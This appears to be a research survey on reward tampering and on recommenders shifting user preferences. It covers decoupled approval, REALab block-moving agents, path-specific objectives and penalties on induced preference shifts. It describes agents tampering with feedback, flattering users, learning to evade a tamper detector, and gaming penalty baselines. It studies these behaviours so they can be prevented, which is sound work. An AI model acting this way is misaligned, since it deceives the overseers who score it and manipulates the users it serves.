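Uesato and colleagues explain their method by comparing it to a supervisor who reviews everything. The agent describes its next action, and the supervisor scores it before the agent acts. If the agent proposes slipping her a drug that makes her approve of everything, she scores that proposal before she is drugged, so the drug cannot raise the score.

Uesato and colleagues call this scheme impractical because someone has to be available before every action. Decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later. By then the agent may have tampered with her answers, that is, improperly influenced the process that produces its feedback. But she is asked about an action drawn at random, separately from the one the agent took. In any given round, therefore, using the drug doesn't make a question about the drug more likely.

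### An example with two actions

Suppose an assistant has two actions, *help* and *tamper*, and currently takes each half the time. The user's true approval is 1 for helping and 0 for tampering. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever score she reports in that round.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Reported approval |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 1 |
| Help | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Help | 11 |
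| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

Ordinary approval learning only uses people's approval of the action the assistant took, so it includes only the first and last rows. In those rows, helping appears to be worth 1 and tampering 10, so the assistant learns to tamper.

In decoupled learning, all four rows occur equally often. The answers to questions about helping are 1 or 11, which average 6, and the answers to questions about tampering are 0 or 10, which average 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the true difference of 1 remains and the assistant learns to help.

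### The policy-gradient algorithm

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, by making an action more likely when the feedback on it is high. The decoupled version works as follows:

1. The designer chooses starting values for the parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine the policy $\pi_\theta$.
2. At the start of each round, the agent observes the current state $s$.
3. It draws an action $a$ from its policy, and then makes a second, independent draw from the same policy to get a query $k$.
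4. It carries out $a$, which moves the world to a new state $s'$. It then receives the supervisor's reported approval of $k$, which is $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. Here $\delta(s,k)$ is her true approval of $k$, and $c_{s'}$ is the distortion in the new state.
5. It changes its parameters to $\theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and begins the next round.

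The gradient in the last step points in the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The action $a$ does not appear in that step. If the agent set $k = a$ in the third step, the procedure would be ordinary approval learning.

The update also uses only this round's answer, so an action gets no credit for later approval. This is myopic optimization, and it gives the agent no reason to set up future tampering.

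The proof assumes that the distortion is the same for every query. It can depend on what the agent did, because the new state does, but it has to raise or lower all answers equally. The average update then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

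The first part is the update that the agent would make if nobody had tampered with anything. The second part is a product of two averages only because the draws are independent: the distortion depends on $a$, and the gradient depends on $k$. The last factor is always zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

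Probabilities must add up to 1, so an agent can make one action more likely only by making others less likely. If every action receives the same bonus, the bonuses' effects on the probabilities cancel out.

In the two-action example, the distortion cancels out. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of helping. When both actions are equally likely, the gradient is $+0.5$ for a question about helping and $-0.5$ for a question about tampering. The four rows of the table then change $\theta$ by 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5. These changes average 0.25, the same as they would without any distortion. Ordinary approval learning uses only the changes of 0.5 and −5, which average −2.25, so it moves toward tampering.

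The cancellation holds only on average. The largest single push in the example is 22 times the average, so the agent may need many answers before the useful signal stands out from the noise. That is a lot of work if people have to supply the answers. The proof also concerns the average direction of each step, and Uesato and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees where a neural network's training will end up.

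### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's approval and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Separate draws are not enough for this algorithm, because the policy that makes both draws changes during training.

Suppose the assistant goes through two phases of 100 rounds each. In the first phase, its estimates favor tampering, so in each round it has a 0.9 probability of tampering and, in a separate draw, a 0.9 probability of asking about tampering. In the second phase, its estimates favor helping, and the same probabilities apply to helping and asking about helping. The true approvals and the added 10 are as before.

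| Phase | Questions about helping | Average answer | Questions about tampering | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering favored | 10 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Helping favored | 90 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Both together | 100 | 2.8 | 100 | 8.2 |

Helping scores one point higher than tampering in each phase, but tampering scores far higher when the learner pools the answers across phases. The assistant asked most of its questions about tampering while it was also tampering a lot, so tampering received most of the inflated answers. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding because the policy affects both what the agent does and what it asks about.

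Their remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which divides the size of each update by the probability of asking that question:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_0}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k\mid s)},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a constant, $M(s)$ counts visits to the state, and $\pi_K$ is the policy for choosing queries. An answer to a rare question then moves the estimate further. In the example, this gives the two phases equal weight, and the averages come out at 6 for helping and 5 for tampering. The policy-gradient version needs no such correction because the gradient of a log-probability already includes a division by the probability.

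Uesato and colleagues checked this on a small task with the same true approvals and the same distortion of 10, using 100 runs from random starting estimates. With the correction, decoupled Q-learning favored the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning never did. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in 95 runs and failed only from starting points where the agent hardly ever tried the right action. On 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states and four actions, the decoupled policy gradient succeeded on all of them, and the ordinary approval version succeeded on 35%.

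### Tampering that raises approval only of itself

A button that adds 10 to every score satisfies the assumption behind these results. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, and they point to *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise their own reported approval.

Suppose tampering adds 10 to the user's approval of tampering and doesn't change her approval of helping. If the assistant tampers half the time, she always scores helping at 1 when asked about it, but she scores tampering at 10 if the assistant has tampered and 0 if it hasn't, for an average of 5. Decoupled learning then favors tampering, as ordinary approval learning does.

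More generally, if the assistant tampers in a share $p$ of rounds, tampering has an average score of $10p$ and helping has a score of 1. Decoupled learning therefore fails whenever the assistant tampers in more than a tenth of rounds. Training then makes tampering more frequent, which raises its average score further. If the assistant tampers in less than a tenth of rounds, training makes tampering rarer. Two copies of the same assistant could end up with opposite habits because one happened to start out tampering slightly more. This is a numerical example of Christiano's qualification, since the best-scoring action depends on what the agent already tends to do.

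The stronger the effect, the less tampering it takes to mislead decoupled learning. If tampering raises its own approval by $b$, the true difference is $g$, and the assistant tampers with probability $p$, decoupled learning fails when $p > g/b$. With a true difference of 1, an effect of 2 misleads the learner only if the assistant tampers more than half the time, while an effect of 100 misleads it if the assistant tampers in more than one round in a hundred. Decoupling still gives some protection, because ordinary approval learning goes wrong whenever $b$ is greater than $g$, however rare the tampering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to later work.

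Persuasion looks more like this case than like the button, because a persuasive assistant usually changes which actions its user favors rather than making her happier with everything. If the assistant argues that it should handle her decisions for her, her approval of that arrangement rises and her approval of being consulted may fall.

The user's opinion of some other action can shift too. In the dinner example, persuasion raises her rating of pasta from 3 to 9, while varied meals rate 6. Suppose the assistant persuades her on a share $p$ of evenings, just before she answers its question, and the effect wears off by morning. Pasta's average rating is then $3 + 6p$, which is higher than the rating for varied meals when $p$ is above one half. The persuasion itself may earn no approval, and the assistant had no incentive to create the taste for pasta, but it ends up serving pasta because of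 that taste.

Chatbots pose a more basic difficulty because their actions are text, which a user has to read in order to rate. A manipulative reply may therefore influence her just as much when she is only asked to rate it as when the chatbot actually sends it. Christiano's 2016 essay anticipates a similar problem. The scheme requires that the learner cannot find proposals that damage the operator's judgment merely because she looks at them. He leaves open whether AI assistants could protect an operator from systems much more intelligent than she is.

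### Apples and movable blocks

The main experiment uses REALab, a simulated world in which an agent can physically interfere with its feedback (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulators deliver rewards to the learning algorithm through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect. REALab stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block changes the next reading, and moving the other changes all later readings.

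The blocks stand in for the user in Kumar and colleagues' personal-assistant example, and a moved block represents a change in her preferences or in what she reports. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward in that example by her idealized preferences before any manipulation. They therefore score an agent by its true reward, while it learns only from readings it may have altered.

In the Unlock Door task, the agent moves around a large room and collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

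Uesato and colleagues simulated the approval instead of collecting it from people. They first trained an agent with secure rewards, then used its estimates of each action's long-term value as the approval signal. This signal neither rewarded nor penalized tampering as such. They counted an episode as tampered if the reading differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point, and they averaged the results over two random seeds.

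| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent pursued the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental contact. The decoupled agent had the same rate. Returns varied by up to a point between seeds, so the difference in return between the two approval agents is too small to mean much. For the Q-learning agents, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12% and raised the return from 9.5 to 11.9. Without the importance-sampling correction, the decoupled agent tampered in 19% of episodes.

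Most of the improvement over standard learning came before decoupling. Tampering fell from 78% to 18% with the ordinary approval agent, which was myopic and had a good approver. That agent tampered only if it came across a block on its way to the apples. Decoupling accounts for the further drop to 6%. Its importance in another task would depend on how often the agent encounters opportunities to tamper in the normal course of the task, and a chatbot encounters one in every conversation. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when the task requires talking to the supervisor than when it involves moving inanimate objects.

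A second task, with objects to collect and others to avoid, shows that the amount of tampering depends heavily on the approver. This time Uesato and colleagues trained the approver to avoid tampering, and all the approval agents, including those without decoupling, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. In the Unlock Door task, they also penalized an agent trained with standard learning whenever a detector caught it tampering, but the agent eventually learned to avoid detection.

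However, blocks are easier for the method to handle than a person would be. Moving a block shifts the reading by about the same amount whichever action the reading is about, which is close to what the proof assumes. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method can also work where this assumption fails, and they think it may fail to some extent in REALab. But the experiment includes nothing like an argument that makes a person approve of one action and disapprove of another.

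No published experiment appears to have tested decoupled approval with a language model or with real people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes it as a "particularly pure version" of process-based feedback, in which people evaluate individual steps instead of results. However, the paper lists protection against tampering among the benefits that still lack empirical support, and its own experiments with language models concern arithmetic. In the closest later work, *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained language models with myopic optimization and an overseer's approval, but did not use a separately drawn query.

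### What the supervisor has to foresee

Myopic training leaves all the planning to the supervisor. An action whose benefits come next month gets credit only if she sees its value today. For example, the dinner assistant might offer to teach her to cook, which means a burnt meal tonight and better ones for years. If she rates the offer by tonight's meal, the assistant will learn not to teach her.

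Decoupling makes a human supervisor's work harder because she has to judge an action the assistant may never take by imagining its consequences. The simulated approver in REALab did not have this difficulty because it had already learned the long-term value of every action in that task. A human supervisor could judge better after seeing real consequences, but waiting for them would also let actions influence their own ratings.

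Even a supervisor with perfect foresight needs to know what the agent can do. Uesato and colleagues point out that their approver rates each action as if the agent would act perfectly from then on. Such an approver might approve of starting a soufflé because an expert cook would make it well, even if the assistant will burn it. Ideally, the rating would depend on the agent's current skill and change as the agent improves, but they think this would be an unnatural way for people to give feedback.

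A supervisor who only names her favorite action can also encourage reckless behavior without ever approving of it, if the agent thinks she knows something it does not. In an example from Christiano's 2014 essay, Arthur wants to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off the bridge, so he crosses. To prevent this, Hugh has to give a terrible rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty to needless caution, or else rate the decision by what Arthur could have known.

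### Changes of mind that last

Decoupling separates the supervisor's answer from the action taken in the same round, but earlier actions can still have affected her answer. If they have made her more generous about everything, this only adds noise. In REALab, a moved block can distort every reading for the rest of an episode, but the approval agents can still learn because the distortion affects all actions equally.

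Keeping an influence rare doesn't protect against it if it causes a lasting change in what a person favors. Suppose a writer asks an assistant for comments on her drafts, and at first she rates honest criticism 6 and flattery 3. The assistant occasionally flatters her while it explores, and after some weeks she rates criticism 5 and flattery 7. All her later ratings come from this changed judgment, so flattery wins even if the assistant hasn't flattered her for a month. The independent draws don't help either, because she no longer judges as she did at first.

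The change in the writer's taste was a side effect, in the sense used earlier, and the assistant had no incentive to cause it. The early flattery received a 3 when criticism would have received a 6, so training discouraged it. Once her taste had changed, training encouraged flattery because she now approved of it.

Decoupled approval treats welcome changes the same way. The check in the previous section discarded the new ratings from the user who had taken up cooking, but decoupled approval would learn from them. It cannot distinguish her change of mind from the writer's.

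## Recommenders scored by the preferences users would have had

The writer's current ratings reward flattery because her assistant has sometimes flattered her. Her ratings from the first week don't, but they leave out everything she has learned about writing since then. A third option is to score the assistant with a *counterfactual reward function*, which predicts how she would rate its comments today if it had never flattered her.

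### One diagram for two worlds

The designer starts by fixing a *safe policy*, a simple rule of behavior that should hardly affect the user's judgment and that training never changes. For the writer's assistant, the rule might be to correct spelling and offer no opinions. Let $\tilde\Theta_t$ be the settings that the reward function would have at time $t$ if the assistant had followed this rule from the start. The assistant then chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

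$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t).$$

The states $S_t$ are the ones that really occur. The writer receives the assistant's real comments, and its score is the one she would have given those comments if it had only ever corrected her spelling.

The causal influence diagram for this design contains most variables twice. The agent chooses the actions in the first copy, which represents what really happens, and the safe policy chooses them in the second. Events that neither policy affects, such as a writing course the user takes, are the same in both. The reward has arrows from the states in the first copy and the reward function in the second. No arrow runs from the agent's actions into the second copy, so the agent can't change the judgment used to score it.

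The agent can still gain by finding out what that judgment is, because it never observes the second world and has to infer the judgment from the user it deals with. Suppose the writer now says she prefers short sentences. If she learned this on her course, she would prefer them in both worlds, but if she picked it up from the assistant, she would prefer them only in this one. An assistant that can tell the difference will score higher, so it has a reason to ask her. It also has a reason not to share its own opinions, so that her answers stay informative. Under the three assumptions from the rocks-and-diamonds example, more information is the only thing it can gain by influencing her judgment.

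The agent can learn to predict the second world if people form their judgments by the same stable process in both worlds. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the settings can predict that the user would reward diamonds under this policy, so it collects diamonds from the start.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of safe policy. If the designer had chosen standing still, the agent would never have reached the user in the second world, and the settings there would still reward rocks. The agent would then gather rocks even if the user corrected the settings in the real world, because that correction would not have happened under the safe policy.

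The same thing can happen with a person's real change of mind. Say the dinner assistant serves oysters to a user who has never tried them. She expected to rate them 7, but after one bite she rates them 1. Under a safe policy that lists local restaurants alphabetically, she would never have ordered oysters and would still expect to like them, so the assistant keeps serving them. One safeguard is to have the assistant plan as if its method of predicting her judgment will never change. It then has no reason to stop her from changing the method, and she can tell it to use her current judgment instead.

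### Cutting the path through a user's preferences

Counterfactual reward functions still rely on the privacy assumption, which a person's taste violates. Farquhar and colleagues developed a more general method, *path-specific objectives*, that doesn't need this assumption. It divides the state of the world into an ordinary part $S_t$ and a *delicate* part $Z_t$, which for a recommender is the user's preferences.

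A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate attempts to influence it could easily do harm. Political opinions qualify because there may be no defensible way to rank them. The price of a financial asset may qualify because moving it on purpose can count as illegal market manipulation. The designer has to decide which variables to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their experiment, they treat users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the service, because they think a service may fairly win loyalty by being good.

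To score an action, the designer removes the arrows that lead into the delicate variables from the agent's actions and from the ordinary state, beginning at the moment of choice. Both sets of arrows have to go, because a user's taste depends on the dinners she eats as well as on what the assistant tells her. The delicate variables then need values from somewhere else, and the designer fills in the ones they would have had under a default action $\bar a$. The score of an action $a$ is

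$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

which is the total reward if the agent takes $a$ now and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate variables develop as they would have under $\bar a$.

This removes the assistant's reason to criticize pasta to the user who was about to cook for herself. With the path cut, her taste and her cooking follow their default course whatever the assistant does tonight. The later dinners then add the same amount to the score either way, so serving her a good dinner tonight is the better choice.

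Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate variables.

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those predicted if a trusted policy took over | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | Those predicted by a rule for how preferences usually develop | The designer knows the usual pattern of change |
| Fixed | Those recorded at one moment and held constant | Preferences change little |

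These baselines cover several earlier designs. Current-reward-function optimization uses a fixed baseline. Decoupled approval uses a policy baseline, where the trusted policy is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time.

The policy baseline in the table starts from the user's current state, whereas the counterfactual reward function starts from the beginning of the interaction. The later starting point solves the oyster problem, because the user's dislike of oysters is already part of her current state. But the writer's acquired taste for flattery is also part of her current state, so it counts in the score too. A later starting point therefore preserves more of what the user has learned from the system, but also more of the system's influence on her preferences.

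No experiment can measure these scores beyond a single step. For example, yesterday's dinner affects both the user's taste and, through the leftovers, her options tonight. To calculate the score, designers have to combine the leftovers from the real dinner with the taste she would have had after the default dinner, a combination that no real evening can produce. They therefore need a simulation, or extra assumptions about how the two effects combine.

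A small example shows how a fixed baseline works. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too much time and earns a reward of only 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. The written reward includes no penalty for pushing the person into the river, so a standard agent does that and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

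Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random one time in ten, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. The baseline is the person's current position, and after an accident the agent took the short path and collected the 10. The researchers evaluated the agents with a second score that subtracts 11 for pushing. The standard agent got −1, the path-specific agent got 1, and the version with random actions averaged 0.9. The researchers think it is often right for an agent to adapt to such accidents. But a recommender that adapts this way can take advantage of a change in taste that it caused by accident.

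### Ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article

The researchers tested all three baselines in a simulated content recommender, which they took from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and each round has four steps:

1. The program draws some users, and more loyal types turn up more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, picks a type of article for each user.
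3. The user clicks with a probability that depends on her interest in that type. A click earns the recommender 1 point.
4. Users who click become more loyal. All users become slightly more interested in whatever type they saw, whether or not they clicked.

The networks learn from clicks. Every ten rounds, the program also replaces the worst recommenders in a population with copies of the best. A recommender whose users have developed strong, predictable tastes gets more clicks and is more likely to be copied, so this selection rewards recommenders that change their users' tastes.

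Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used in the selection. With the fixed baseline, they counted the clicks users would have made with their original interests. With the policy baseline, they used the interests users would have developed from seeing random articles. With the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favorite topic grew slightly more appealing every round.

The simulation ran 100 times for 2,000 rounds, and drift was measured as the angle between users' starting and current preferences. All three baselines slowed the drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did marginally better. The recommendations stayed about as accurate as before, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Holding the original preferences fixed, which requires no prediction, worked nearly as well as simulating a second history. That may not hold for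 real users, whose preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had proposed a different remedy, which moves the recommenders to new groups of users every round so that none of them benefits for long from the changes it causes. In this simulation, the remedy reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

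Accurate recommendations still cause some drift in a user's preferences as a side effect, even if the score gives no credit for it. A recommender that has identified her favorite topic may show it nearly every time, while a random one shows it about one time in ten, so the accurate one strengthens her interest in the topic about ten times as often.

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if behavior with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are stable. In their example of an unstable variable, the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalize her, so a recommender that served her present interests would radicalize her with no incentive to do so.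 They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hold them under pressure from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

### Predicting a recommender's effects before release

A designer who worries about side effects can penalize the changes themselves. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it, and training it to avoid changes that nobody has judged safe. (The paper about Alice and her fast food came two years later.)

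Their model represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x$. Her engagement with the item is $u_t^\top x$, which is high when the two point in the same direction. The recommender shows her a selection of items, called a slate, and she picks one. A platform can record slates and choices but never sees preferences, so the method has to assume a rule that connects them:

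$$P(x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\; P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta x^\top u_t}.$$

Here $P(s_t=x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and a larger $\beta$ means that she more reliably picks what she likes.

A neural network takes the user's past slates and choices and estimates her next preferences as a probability distribution. The choice rule uses this distribution to predict her next choice, and training compares the prediction with what she chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program draws a slate from it, simulates the user's choice, adds both to her history and repeats.

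The penalty requires a harder estimate because the old recommender has already influenced the platform's existing users. The researchers want to estimate what a user would like today if she had used a different recommender since joining the platform. One network infers her initial preferences from her later choices, and another uses that estimate to simulate what would have happened with the other recommender.

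Carroll and colleagues treat two courses as safe. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences $u_0$. In the other, her preferences develop as they would if she saw random slates, which the researchers call *natural preference shifts*. They measure the distance between the real course and a safe one by

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi-(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t^\pi$ is the item she picks under the recommender $\pi$ and $u_t^\pi$ is the preference she has developed under it. This is how much more she likes the items in her history than she would have liked them if her preferences had changed safely. It can miss a change that doesn't affect her view of those items. For example, a user may have learned to despise a kind of music that the recommender never plays her.

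The recommender maximizes engagement minus $\nu_1$ times the distance from the initial preferences and $\nu_2$ times the distance from the natural ones. Both distances contain her present engagement, so the terms combine into

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r(u_t^\pi)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is her engagement with the same chosen items under each set of preferences. The penalized score is therefore a weighted average of three judgments: those of the user as she is, as she was at the start, and as she would have been with random slates. The experiments gave all three equal weight.

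### Results with simulated users

The users in these experiments were all simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check the estimates. Carroll and colleagues placed preferences and items on a circle, so that each choice contributes between −1 and 1 to engagement. Users gradually adopt preferences that would give them more enjoyment from the feed they expect. Their preferences start near 130 degrees. Their choices are more predictable around 80 degrees, and especially around 270, so a recommender can get more engagement in those regions. With random slates of items, users drift toward 80 degrees.

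The researchers trained short-sighted recommenders, which optimize only for the user's next choice, and far-sighted ones, which also count later choices. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users when training and evaluation both used the true rules of user behavior.

| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
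| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users toward 270 degrees. If these users had seen random slates instead, they would have developed preferences that made them dislike, on balance, what they were now choosing. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, planning ahead became an advantage, and the far-sighted recommender kept users closest to both safe courses.

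However, users' present engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Their original selves would have liked the chosen items more (6.21), so to some extent the recommender was serving preferences that users no longer had. The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum in the last column, so their high totals show that the training worked. Whether users benefited depends on how well that sum measures what is good for them.

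On a real platform, the designer would have to use the learned model for both training and evaluation. The next table compares the true sums for the far-sighted recommenders with the learned model's estimates.

| Far-sighted recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained with true behavior | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained with true behavior | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained with learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
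| Penalized, trained with learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well with the learned model as with the true rules. In both kinds of training, the penalized recommender's estimated score was also well above the unpenalized one's, although the estimates reversed the order of the two penalized recommenders, whose true sums are close. The model's largest errors were overestimates for the unpenalized recommenders. For the one trained with true behavior, it estimated engagement under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. A designer could use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but approving one because its estimated score was above some threshold would be risky.

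The test conditions were also favorable to the method. In half of the training data, the old recommender showed random slates 80% of the time, so the data included plenty of behavior close to the baseline the model had to estimate. Commercial platforms rarely have much data like this. The estimates remained reasonably accurate when the researchers gave the method a moderately wrong rule for how users choose, but they got worse as the rule became more wrong. Carroll and colleagues also note that they deliberately chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would manipulate its users, and that not every real setting will be like this.

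### Removing an incentive and penalizing an effect

A path-specific objective makes the recommender indifferent to how its users' preferences change, while a penalty rewards it for keeping them near a chosen course. The penalty can therefore counteract side effects, such as the user's drift toward pasta because the assistant happened to serve it while the shops were closed. A path-specific assistant whose baseline starts tonight will serve her pasta, since she now likes it. An assistant with the penalty adds up the ratings of her present, initial and natural selves. Pasta gets 9 from her present self and 3 from each of the others, for a total of 15. A varied meal gets 6 from all three, for a total of 18, so the assistant goes back to variety.

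The penalty still leaves an incentive to shape her, because her changed judgment counts for a third of the score. Suppose she would originally have rated the pasta 5 instead of 3, and everything else in the ten-evening example stays the same. Each evening of plain help then earns 18 points from the three judgments. Shaping earns nothing on the first evening and $9+5+5=19$ on every later one. The totals are equal after 19 evenings, and shaping scores higher over any longer period. If only her original judgment counted, shaping would never score higher, because she would rate every pasta dinner below a varied one.

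A penalty can also make a system resist changes it didn't cause. If a friend introduces a user to jazz and the model of natural shifts doesn't account for the friend's influence, her new taste counts as a departure from the safe course. The recommender then scores better by steering her back toward her old tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which a penalty based on initial preferences alone would encourage. They hope that combining several imperfect standards will limit the damage from each.

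An agent may also be able to lower a penalty by changing the comparison used to calculate it. The blog post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized whenever its actions change how easily it could reach a red one. The robot can do better by temporarily disabling its ability to move toward the red button, which it was not going to do anyway. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalties.

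The estimate of a user's initial preferences comes from choices she made while using the recommender, so the recommender could in principle learn a similar trick and show slates that mislead the estimator. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the baseline not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. There is no sign that this happened in the simulations, since the penalized recommender trained on the learned model also did well by the true rules.

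### Doing nothing on a platform that has to show something

A feed needs content to be useful, whereas a dinner assistant can stay silent. Carroll and colleagues start from an ideal in which the user has access to all content, can take all of it in, and has full control over how her preferences develop. No such user exists, so they use random slates of content, which at least keep the recommender from choosing what she sees.

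Random slates still depend on what the catalogue contains. The simulation spread items evenly around the circle, but if half of a real catalogue were crime drama, the "natural" user would see crime drama half the time and might well come to like it. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, while a real person shown random films would probably close the app. Picking an item can itself change preferences. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

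The way a platform presents items can also influence people's judgments. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated songs after a recommender indicated whether they would like them. These cues changed people's ratings, particularly when they trusted the recommender. A random slate labeled as personal recommendations could therefore influence people too, at least until they stopped trusting the recommendations.

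A random feed can also be harmful. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) compares policies that balance clicks against the probability of harm as users' preferences change. For the action genre, the probability of harm was 0.162 under the uniform (random) policy and 0.055 under the paper's recommended policy. If users do worse with random content, the preferences they would develop under it are a poor guide to what is safe.

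Some platforms have run something close to a random baseline on real users. The experiment behind *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) replaced treated users' personal profiles, the lists of numbers that the algorithm uses to represent each person's tastes, with random profiles clustered around the average of all users. Treated users therefore saw roughly what the algorithm would show an average person, and the change was largest for people with extreme preferences. This is a reasonable way to turn personalization off, but it replaces the user's own tastes with those of the average user.

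A chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows, seems more neutral. In a 2023 experiment on the social network X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

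The researchers trace part of this difference to the accounts that people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and those accounts stay in the chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. After seven weeks, in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues could record, the share of chronological-feed posts that came from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for users assigned to the algorithm than for users who had never switched. A designer who measured "natural" preferences by switching existing users to a chronological feed would therefore count some of the algorithm's earlier influence as natural.

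Other explanations remain possible. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select, and such people may respond differently to new content in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The experiment also doesn't show whether X's algorithm had an incentive to change opinions or did so as a side effect. Either way, the experiment counts against treating political opinions as fully stable, though the effects were small and party identification didn't change.

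Ordinary platform records may not be enough to reconstruct a user's earlier judgment. The news app studied in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) stores only each user's current preference profile, without a full history of edits, so later versions overwrite the initial preferences. Simulated users could fill some of the gaps. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulating users rated action and horror films higher after a recommender had shown them nothing else for more than 20 pages. This reproduces a known effect of repeated exposure, but it doesn't establish how quickly real people's tastes would change.

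No published experiment appears to have trained a recommender for real users on a counterfactual score, a path-specific objective or a penalty on preference shifts. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists general obstacles to experiments on live platforms, including the platforms' own policies and short observation periods. Platforms themselves can run large experiments. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers randomly changed which kinds of titles Netflix users saw for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. They wanted to measure how recommendations affect what people choose to watch, and five weeks may be too short for tastes to change much.

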